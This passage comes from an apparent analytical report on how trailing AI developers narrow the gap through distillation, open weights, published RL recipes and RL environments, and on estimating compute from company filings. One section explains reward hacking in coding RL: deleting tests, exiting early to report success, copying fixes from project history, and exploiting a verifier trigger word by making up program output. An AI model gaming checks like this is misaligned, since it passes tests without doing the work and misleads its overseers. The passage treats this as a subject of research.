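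The RL compute saved is larger than that, because the RL model would have needed more training to catch up. At the slope Ord read from OpenAI's o1 chart, 16.5 points per order of magnitude, closing the 25.6-point gap on AIME would take about 36 times as much RL. Matching the distilled model through RL would then take more than 100 times as much compute as distilling it. This is a guess, since o1 is a different model and the smaller model might level off before it reached 72.6 per cent.

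DeepSeek's RL run could also have been better. In March 2025 ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, an RL method that brought the same base model to 50 per cent on AIME with half as many training steps. Using that result as the starting point, the estimate falls to between 40 and 60 times.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison. Alibaba took a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from a teacher's traces, then trained one copy with RL and another with on-policy distillation. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many, and raised the score from 55.0 to 74.4 per cent.

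All these figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. A developer that has to train its own teacher saves compute only if it wants several students, while a follower that uses someone else's teacher gets the whole saving.

Distillation sometimes needs very few reasoning traces. In early 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and to 56.7 per cent when they made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 questions they had collected gave no better results. The model can't have learned much mathematics from a thousand examples, so it probably learned to apply at length what it already knew from pretraining.

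A model can learn from a copy of itself that has seen the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the efficiency of this method at 50 to 100 times that of RL. The method doesn't need a stronger teacher, so the leader can use it too.

### Distillation before RL

Distillation doesn't always work better than RL. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of small models on the same questions with each method, and RL gave higher accuracy in almost every case. Their main teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RL training, was much closer to its students than R1 was to its own. Distillation's advantage seems to depend on a teacher that is far ahead of its students.

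They got the best accuracy from distillation followed by RL, though they could test this only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. RL improved first-attempt accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation did more to raise the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. Yue and colleagues had also found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which their RL models did not. In Alibaba's experiment, the share of AIME problems solved within 64 attempts also rose with on-policy distillation and stayed the same with RL, but the rise was one problem out of 30.

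These results suggest that the order matters because RL can learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves, and distillation increases the number of such problems. A developer can also combine the two in a single stage. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) adds a teacher to RL, which takes only slightly more compute per token than RL alone. The student soon learns the teacher's more concise reasoning, and the shorter attempts can save more compute than the teacher adds.

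A follower that distils can get most of the way up its teacher's RL curve with little compute. To go further, it needs the next tenfold increase in RL compute, like any other developer at that level.

### Where distillation falls short

Smaller students retain less of the teacher's ability. Among the models distilled from R1, the AIME score falls from 72.6 per cent at 32 billion parameters to 28.9 per cent at 1.5 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which small students learned more from short traces by smaller teachers than from long ones. But in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, a teacher trained to be brief produced a weaker student than an equally accurate teacher that wrote at length. The best trace length probably depends on the student.

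The gains are also narrower than the usual benchmarks suggest. Three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were about maths or programming. Epoch AI estimates that learning from R1 was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute several-fold on GPQA Diamond, but by several orders of magnitude on a maths benchmark. The "mini" models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones are similarly uneven. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

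Followers also depend on what the leader chooses to show. Javaheri and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return only a summary of a model's reasoning with its answer. A follower can still see final answers, programs and an agent's actions, but not most of the intermediate steps that made R1's traces so useful. The leader can also keep its strongest model to itself or sell it only to selected customers, which leaves followers nothing to copy until a later release.

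### Published recipes

Developers use most of their compute on experiments, so a follower saves a lot of compute by reading about methods that someone else has tested. DeepSeek published GRPO, the RL method behind R1, in 2024. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well each attempt will score. GRPO instead compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't need this second model.

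ByteDance and Tsinghua then showed how much the details matter. On their base model, a plain version of GRPO reached 30 per cent on AIME 2024, while their own method, DAPO, reached 50 per cent. One of DAPO's changes was to discard groups of attempts that all got the same score. ByteDance and Tsinghua released the method, the code and the training problems.

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 chip-hours to test RL recipes, almost three times what DeepSeek used for R1's post-training. Anyone who adopts their recipe can skip most of that testing. Followers can also copy the order of the training stages. Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, lists the stages that several developers have published. For GLM-5, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI ran RL first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and finally on general tasks. Microsoft AI trained three specialists separately,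 combined them by fine-tuning one model on their traces, and finished with more RL.

The Allen Institute for AI went furthest with Olmo 3, releasing the data, the code and the checkpoints from each stage. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its training included distillation, so Epoch AI treats the factor of 6 as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

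These savings narrow the gap only if the follower gains more from them than the leader, who can read the same papers. A follower also needs time to make a method work. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. An academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with about half the compute, but the team's version was less accurate. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, despite everything they could copy.

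### Starting from a downloaded model

Open weights are the parameters of a trained model that its developer lets anyone download. A follower that starts from them can skip pretraining. V3's training took 95 per cent of the GPU-hours for V3 and R1 combined, so a company that downloaded V3 and repeated R1's post-training would need only the other 5 per cent.

Open weights give followers a good starting point for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days passed before open models matched the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

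A follower that downloads a pretrained model can spend all of its own compute on RL and inference. In the earlier example, the leader has 30 units each for pretraining, RL and inference, while the follower has 10 in all. The follower puts 8 into pretraining and 1 into each of the others, so it is behind by a factor of 30 in RL and inference. If it instead downloads a model that someone else pretrained with 10 units, it can put 5 units into RL and 5 into inference. The leader's advantage is then a factor of 3 in pretraining and 6 in each of the others.

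American companies also build on Chinese open models. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that other prominent US developers have built products this way. One reason is legal, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones. An American start-up that respects those terms can't distil from the best American models, but it can download a Chinese one. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that if the Chinese developer distilled from an American model, the start-up gets some of the benefit indirectly.

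Open weights help a company least when its own model is already among the best open ones. Moonshot, for example, can't catch up with OpenAI by downloading open models that are no better than its own. The supply of strong open models could also shrink, since Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

### What followers have done

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling from its Claude models without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges by the three combined. In October *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, added Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba, covering about six weeks from April to June 2026. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Lambert has suggested.

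| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering | 288 billion |

SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified these counts. They also cover only Claude, so they would miss any use of OpenAI's or Google's models.

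If the counts are right, all but DeepSeek collected far more text than the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek's exchanges may have mattered more than their number suggests, because in some of them Claude graded answers against a list of criteria to supply rewards for RL. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips and so strengthens the case for export controls. But the fine-tuning needs few of them. Training a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters once on 130 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of V3's pretraining compute. Chips matter much more for the pretraining before fine-tuning and the RL after it.

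Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers later used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation was attractive because the output of one expensive query could be reused. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but don't tell companies to use American models.

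### How much of the progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic says Chinese developers' advances depend on it "in significant part". Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these developers and has long supported export controls, but it also has data that nobody else can see. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

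In July 2026 Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* argued that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it. This is a fair point, because a student model that only imitates its teacher tends to stay behind it. But a small gap doesn't show that distillation contributed little, because a developer that quickly distills each new release could stay close behind for as long as the releases continue.

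The timing doesn't settle the question either. SCSP's chart, which uses an index of more than 50 benchmarks, shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The gap was smallest more than a year before Alibaba's alleged campaign, and DeepSeek, which was responsible for that narrowing, has by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's count. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from the effects of distillation.

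Epoch AI's estimate lies between these positions. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it, and that the savings can be much larger for a developer that cares about only a few skills. It cites Lambert, who thinks that as much data as MiniMax allegedly collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that reasoning well across many kinds of tasks usually takes large-scale RL, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

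The disagreement matters most for predicting what would happen if American developers slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) proposes asking about that scenario instead. It separates what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, and calls the influence of distillation "plausibly significant". A follower that relied mainly on distillation would catch up with the last American release and then slow down too, because it would have no better model to learn from, whereas one with strong RL of its own could keep going and overtake.

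## Environments and verifiers as limits that chips do not remove

A follower that wants to overtake with its own RL needs tasks for its model to practise on. Pretraining could draw on text already on the internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks or pay others to build them. If the tasks are poor or too few, a developer can multiply its RL compute and gain very little.

### What an RL task consists of

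Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for an Epoch AI study. They define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a verifier. The table breaks down a made-up coding task, in which a date library wrongly treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year.

| Part | In this task |
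|---|---|
| Starting state | The library's code from just before a programmer fixed the bug |
| Tools | A terminal and a text editor |
| Instruction | A bug report saying that the library wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year |
| Verifier | Hidden tests for the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 |

At first the test for 1900 fails and the other three pass. An attempt scores 1 if all four pass at the end, and 0 otherwise.

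Developers can build such tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to it. According to Kourabi and Patel, the public collection SWE-rebench started from 450,000 proposed changes and kept those with a clear description and their own tests. A language model worked out how to install each program, and software ran the tests with and without the programmer's fix. The fix had to make every failing test pass without breaking any other. This filtering left 21,336 tasks, less than 5 per cent of the proposed changes.

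### Too easy, too hard or too alike

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that all 16 attempts in a group score the same, and so teach it nothing, is p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. At a success rate of 2 per cent, that happens in 72 per cent of groups. With 64 attempts per group the figure falls to 27 per cent, but each group takes four times as much compute. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time.

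Tasks also become too easy as the model improves. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sort lists of numbers. When all the lists were short, the model mastered them and stopped learning. When many were very long, it learned nothing from most attempts. It learned more efficiently when the software made the lists longer each time the model got 90 per cent of the hardest ones right.

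More tasks of the same kind may not help either. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems, and its scores levelled off early in both cases. They then compared two training sets of 20,000 problems each. In the first, every task was to write a program from examples. The second had 5,000 of these tasks and 5,000 of each of three other kinds, which included predicting a program's output and finding an input that makes a program fail a test. Training on the mixture gave better scores in maths, which was in neither set. In programming, it gave slightly worse scores with one attempt per problem but better scores with ten.

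Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping everything else the same. Each model did better on 50 unfamiliar environments when it had trained on more environments. The number of problems can't explain this, since a single environment can generate as many as the developer wants.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each kind of variety is worth. They took the negative logarithm of the success rate as their loss L and fitted

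L = L∞ + K D^(−α)

D is the number of environments, tasks, or attempts at each task, L∞ is the loss that remains however large D gets, and K and α are constants. The table shows the exponents for maths and programming, and what they imply for a tenfold increase in D.

| Increased tenfold | α | Fall in L − L∞ | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 61% | About the same |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% | About the same |
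| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 22% | About 10 times |

Extra attempts therefore brought the smallest gain and were the only change that needed much more training compute. Adding tasks also helped very little when there were few environments. In one comparison, two runs with equal compute ended 14 percentage points apart because their data was divided differently.

Variety among environments also matters. With the number of environments fixed at 64, training on eight variants of each of eight software projects gave a success rate of 26.1 per cent on unfamiliar projects, against 18.0 per cent for 64 variants of one project. But the models were small, and the largest training budget was about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, to match the best division of resources, putting nearly everything into extra attempts would have needed up to 1.7 times as much compute, which is only 0.23 orders of magnitude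 more.

New environments may help more when a model has already trained for a long time on the same tasks. Zeng and colleagues took a small model that had received over 20,000 GPU-hours of RL and trained it on 400 new environments. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points in 1,100 GPU-hours. Another team had trained for a further 3,600 GPU-hours on the old tasks and gained only 0.49 points. The old tasks weren't quite exhausted, though. Those 3,600 hours raised total RL compute by at most 18 per cent, or 0.07 orders of magnitude, so the gain was about 7 points per order of magnitude, similar to the slopes for Cursor's Composer models on coding tests.

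### How a flawed verifier teaches a model to cheat

In the leap-year task, a model could add only a line that says 1900 is not a leap year. All four tests would pass and the verifier would give the attempt full marks, even though the library would still treat 2100 as a leap year. Training would then make similar shortcuts more likely. Adding a test for 2100 would prevent this particular shortcut.

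*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other ways to get full marks without fixing anything, such as deleting the tests or making the program exit early and report success. The paper studies a less obvious method, in which the model can look up the real fix in a later version because the developer copied the project's whole history into the environment.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found wrong solutions that pass the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from one coding collection, 9 of 112 in another and 2 of 62 in a third. Language models are unreliable at repairing the tests. Of the new tests they wrote, 61.9 per cent rejected the correct solution.

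The harm depends on the kind of error. Suppose a verifier accepts a random fraction *a* of wrong attempts and rejects a random fraction *r* of right ones. The average score of right attempts then exceeds that of wrong ones by

J = 1 − a − r

instead of by 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning as long as J is above zero. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a small model trained on Python problems with J at 0.3 ended up solving about 15 or 16 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent with a correct verifier.

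Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. But because nearly every attempt was accepted, the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off at 64 per cent instead of 86. When the word was "python", the model learned to write a program it couldn't run and make up the output, and its accuracy fell below 1 per cent.

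This can happen even if the word is rare at first. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and one wrong attempt happens to contain the word. All five score 1, so training encourages the wrong attempt as much as each of the right ones. Using the word earns a 1 every time, while reasoning through the problem earns it only sometimes, so the model uses the word more and more. The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how training will turn out.

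A developer can use more compute to get better scoring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. With real tests, its score rose from 0.49 to 0.90. It reached 0.87 when a 30-billion-parameter language model judged the programs instead, but only 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once, and all three work for Handshake AI, which sells training data.

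Gupta and Joshi found no study of how verifier errors affect training on long agent tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the results may not hold as well for other model families.

### What environments cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees gave broadly consistent prices.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
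| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of compute on each task during RL. A faulty $200 task can therefore waste twelve times its price in compute. Interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was the main bottleneck.

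Other accounts from the industry also describe rapid growth. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 environment companies, most of them tiny. They believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen, and that OpenAI spends more in total and has bought hundreds of website copies. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, a manager at Scale AI, a data supplier, told Kantrowitz (2026) that RL made up over half of the company's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Zhan, an investor, said in a conference talk, *The RL Environment Land Grab*, that leading developers are "budgeting billions". People who sell environments or invest in them have an interest in calling them scarce, and few of these figures come from buyers' accounts.

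Even so, environments cost leading AI companies much less than chips do. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI is projected to spend around $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

### Whether followers find it harder

A task costs the same however little compute the buyer has, which puts followers at a disadvantage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 tasks for training agents. At market prices of $200 to $2,000 each, they would have cost $17 million to $170 million. If DeepSeek's total post-training compute budget for that model was only just over a tenth of V3's pretraining cost, it was about $0.5 million at rental prices, or $6 per task. Even at $200 each, the tasks would have cost about 30 times as much as the compute to train on them.

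Leading developers also have more users, whose requests and complaints show which tasks to build. Google owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need to copy them and can see how people use them. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers often prefer fine-tuning on good examples, because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

But followers can buy some of the same environments. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge, a large American supplier, sells to Moonshot and Zhipu AI, and that these purchases played a huge part in improving the two labs' models. They also report that Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper local suppliers.

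Other environments are free. Zeng and colleagues released the code for their 400 environments, and the start-up Prime Intellect runs a public hub where developers can share their own. *Agent World Model* (2026) provides 1,000 environments written by a language model, along with the software that generates them. The researchers built it partly because DeepSeek and Alibaba had described similar systems without releasing them.

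DeepSeek avoided most of the market price by having its own model build the tasks. In one task, a model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and keep to a budget that depends on the hotel's price. Finding a valid plan is hard, but a short program can check one. To build a task, an agent collects data and writes tools for searching it. It writes a simple task with a solution and a verifier, corrects them until the solution passes, and then makes the task harder. DeepSeek kept only the tasks its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, leaving 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

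Several other groups have automated this work. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba turned GitHub changes into tasks and added bugs to working programs to make more. In *Agent-World* (2026), Renmin University and ByteDance built 1,978 environments from real data on the web. As the number used in training increased from zero to about 2,000, the average score on three tests of tool use rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent, though gains slowed after about 500 environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which agents break a computer system to create material for repair tasks.

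These environments are very cheap, at about $4 per environment and 20 cents per task according to He et al., but their quality is a weakness. In 2025, Zeng et al. tried having leading models write environments, but the results were too unreliable, so they wrote all 400 by hand. Running the code catches many faults, but a model that misunderstands a task may write the same mistake into both the solution and the verifier. He et al. found that a mixture of real and model-written environments did worse than real ones alone once it had more than about nine model-written environments for each real one.

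When models write the environments, the shortage of environments also becomes partly a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's filter needs up to 100 attempts at every candidate task, so a lab with more chips can write and test far more candidates. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes agents that build tasks, attempt them and inspect them for ways to cheat, all of which takes inference compute.

Followers seem to be at little disadvantage in maths and programming, where public material is plentiful and software can check the answers. Office work and specialist professions are probably harder for them, because good tasks there depend on commercial software, paid experts and records of real use. A follower can still concentrate on a few such fields. Scale AI's manager told Kantrowitz that RL generalizes only to a limited extent and that developers are already specializing in different kinds of work.

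### What a ratio of RL compute then means

When the leader and the follower both run short of useful tasks, more RL compute helps neither much. Suppose RL on the available environments can add at most 40 points to a score, progress follows the standard curve fitted by Khatri and colleagues, and the leader has 30 times the follower's RL compute. The table shows the gap in points for two followers, one that has used a third of the compute needed for half the total gain and one that has used three times the compute needed for half the total gain.

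| Follower's RL compute | Follower's gain | Leader's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the midpoint | 4 | 39 | 35 |
| Three times the midpoint | 36 | 40 | 4 |

The same ratio of 30 produces a gap of 35 points in one case and 4 in the other. If the leader in the second case also had better environments, which raised its maximum gain to 50 points, the gap would grow to 14. The environments would account for the 10 extra points, and the follower could not make those up by buying more chips to train on its old tasks.

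## What outsiders can and cannot see of reinforcement learning and inference compute

The examples so far use a known ratio of RL compute. Few developers besides DeepSeek publish enough information to calculate it, so outsiders estimate it from a model's size, or from a company's chips or financial accounts. These methods work fairly well for pretraining, but for RL they can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

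### Estimating pretraining

If a developer publishes a model's active parameters and training tokens, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives its pretraining compute directly. Otherwise outsiders start from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilisation

*How to update if pre training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips has a peak speed of about 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If it ran for three months at 40 per cent utilisation, it did about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of these inputs, but none is likely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three.

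### Why RL is harder

The same kind of operation count for RL has many more terms:

C = N × Q × G × L × (2 + 6f)

N is the number of active parameters, Q is the number of questions in the whole run, G is the number of attempts at each question, L is the average number of tokens per attempt, and f is the share of tokens the model learns from. A developer that releases its model reveals N and often none of the others. L can grow more than tenfold during a run, and f can change the total by up to a factor of four. If an outsider guesses each of Q, G and L to within a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, their product will typically be off by a factor of about 7, and at worst by a factor of 27.

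The formula also covers only the run that produced the released model. It leaves out runs that collapsed, attempts made only to check a task's difficulty, and specialist models that the developer later merged into one.

Chip counts and hours give only a rough estimate of RL compute, because utilisation in RL is low and poorly known. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on H800 chips. For RL, they give 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. A million chip-hours of RL could therefore be between 4 × 10²² and 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

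DeepSeek's disclosed GPU-hours favour the lower range of utilisation. If V3's pretraining achieved 23 per cent utilisation, and a GPU-hour of R1-Zero's RL did between a sixteenth and an eighth as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining, the RL ran at roughly 1.5 to 3 per cent, leaving out attention. An RL run with a tenth of the pretraining FLOP costs as much as the pretraining if its utilisation is also a tenth as high.

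### GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that RL for GPT-5, a leading model, could have taken anywhere from 10 to 200 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Its median estimate for the two together is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table splits that total between pretraining and RL in three ways, with the middle row using the geometric mean of 10 and 200 per cent.

| RL relative to pretraining | Pretraining FLOP | RL FLOP |
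|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 200% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

Estimates of total training compute are much less uncertain than estimates of RL compute. If RL compute could be anywhere from 10 to 200 per cent of a given amount of pretraining compute, the total varies by a factor of only 2.7, but RL compute varies by a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. At the slope Ord read from the o1 chart, that difference in RL compute would be worth about 21 points on AIME. The estimate is precise enough to support Epoch AI's claim that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but not to determine whether OpenAI had three times or sixty times a follower's RL compute. xAI's chart for Grok 4 narrowed the range for one model, but gave RL compute only as a proportion of pretraining.

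### Final runs and the research behind them

Company accounts are another source of evidence, because they show what a developer paid for compute even when it discloses nothing about its models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) had to disclose their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of the final training runs (the pretraining and post-training of the models each company released).

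They estimated the FLOP for each released model and converted it into dollars:

Cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds into hours. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00. Since neither price nor utilisation is known exactly, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the likely ranges. They matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development before its release. The last column below is calculated from their shares.

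| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Zhipu AI, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only about 15 times as much on final runs.

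Companies that copy tested methods should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of their compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu AI's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to confirm or reject the prediction, and all three figures are uncertain.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, which is too low because the research spending still includes the work on Hailuo. Zhipu AI's disclosed spending covers computing services it bought from others but not hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent.

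The $5 billion figure for OpenAI comes from press reports of $3 billion for training and a $1 billion accounting charge for research compute. Such a charge covers one year of a larger cost, which Epoch AI assumed OpenAI was spreading over two years. If OpenAI was spreading it over four, total research compute cost $7 billion, and final runs made up about 7 per cent of that.

These are all shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments yields fewer FLOP. If final runs take 10 per cent of the spending and achieve twice the utilisation of experiments, they account for 18 per cent of the FLOP. A follower may also spend whatever it saves by copying on experiments of its own. The share it spends on final runs would then stay low even though copying had worked.

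The share can change quickly within one company too. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, despite its smaller final run, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Research and customers in the accounts

Accounts can also help to separate research from inference for customers. Epoch AI has done this for three companies, in millions of dollars.

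| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Zhipu AI, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Research per dollar of inference | 1.5 | 3.7 | 20 |

If MiniMax's figures are scaled up to a full year, Anthropic was ahead of it by a factor of 22 in research compute and 53 in inference. On Zhipu AI's figures, Anthropic was ahead by a factor of 11 in research compute and 150 in inference. Anthropic's lead was much larger in inference, though most of that compute went to serving more customers. The MiniMax figures are somewhat uncertain, because Denain and Wu give nearly the same research spending for twelve months as this table gives for nine. If twelve months is right, the factor of 22 becomes 29.

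The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents. Anthropic's figures come from press reports and include a gross margin of 40 per cent, from which Epoch AI inferred that inference cost 60 per cent of revenue.

Anthropic has since filed an S-1, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public in the United States. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. This single line covers both research and customers. The filing also gives revenue per dollar of compute, which was 2.08 in the second quarter according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, notes that this ratio includes spending beyond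 serving customers, so it isn't a gross margin.

The filing can be used to check Epoch AI's total for 2025. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of that year. In the last quarter, its revenue was $2.04 billion, a little under 70 cents for each dollar spent on compute, which implies about $3 billion more in compute spending. The sum is roughly $7.4 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $6.8 billion.

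The 2025 split of compute between research and customers can't be carried over to 2026, because Anthropic's gross margin must have risen a great deal. At a margin of 40 per cent, serving customers in the first half of 2026 would have cost 60 per cent of its $16.3 billion revenue, or $9.8 billion, which is more than its entire compute expense.

Palazzolo highlights a much higher margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that margin is revenue minus the cost of the compute used to serve paying customers, inference cost about $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and everything else cost about $6.5 billion. Another definition would give a different split.

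Even an exact split of compute spending would be in dollars, and the price of compute varies. Anthropic's compute expense rose 77 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that $5 billion of the third-quarter total was for short-term compute, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. If the short-term price was double the long-term price, and Anthropic bought no compute at the higher price in the second quarter, the amount of compute it bought rose by only about a third.

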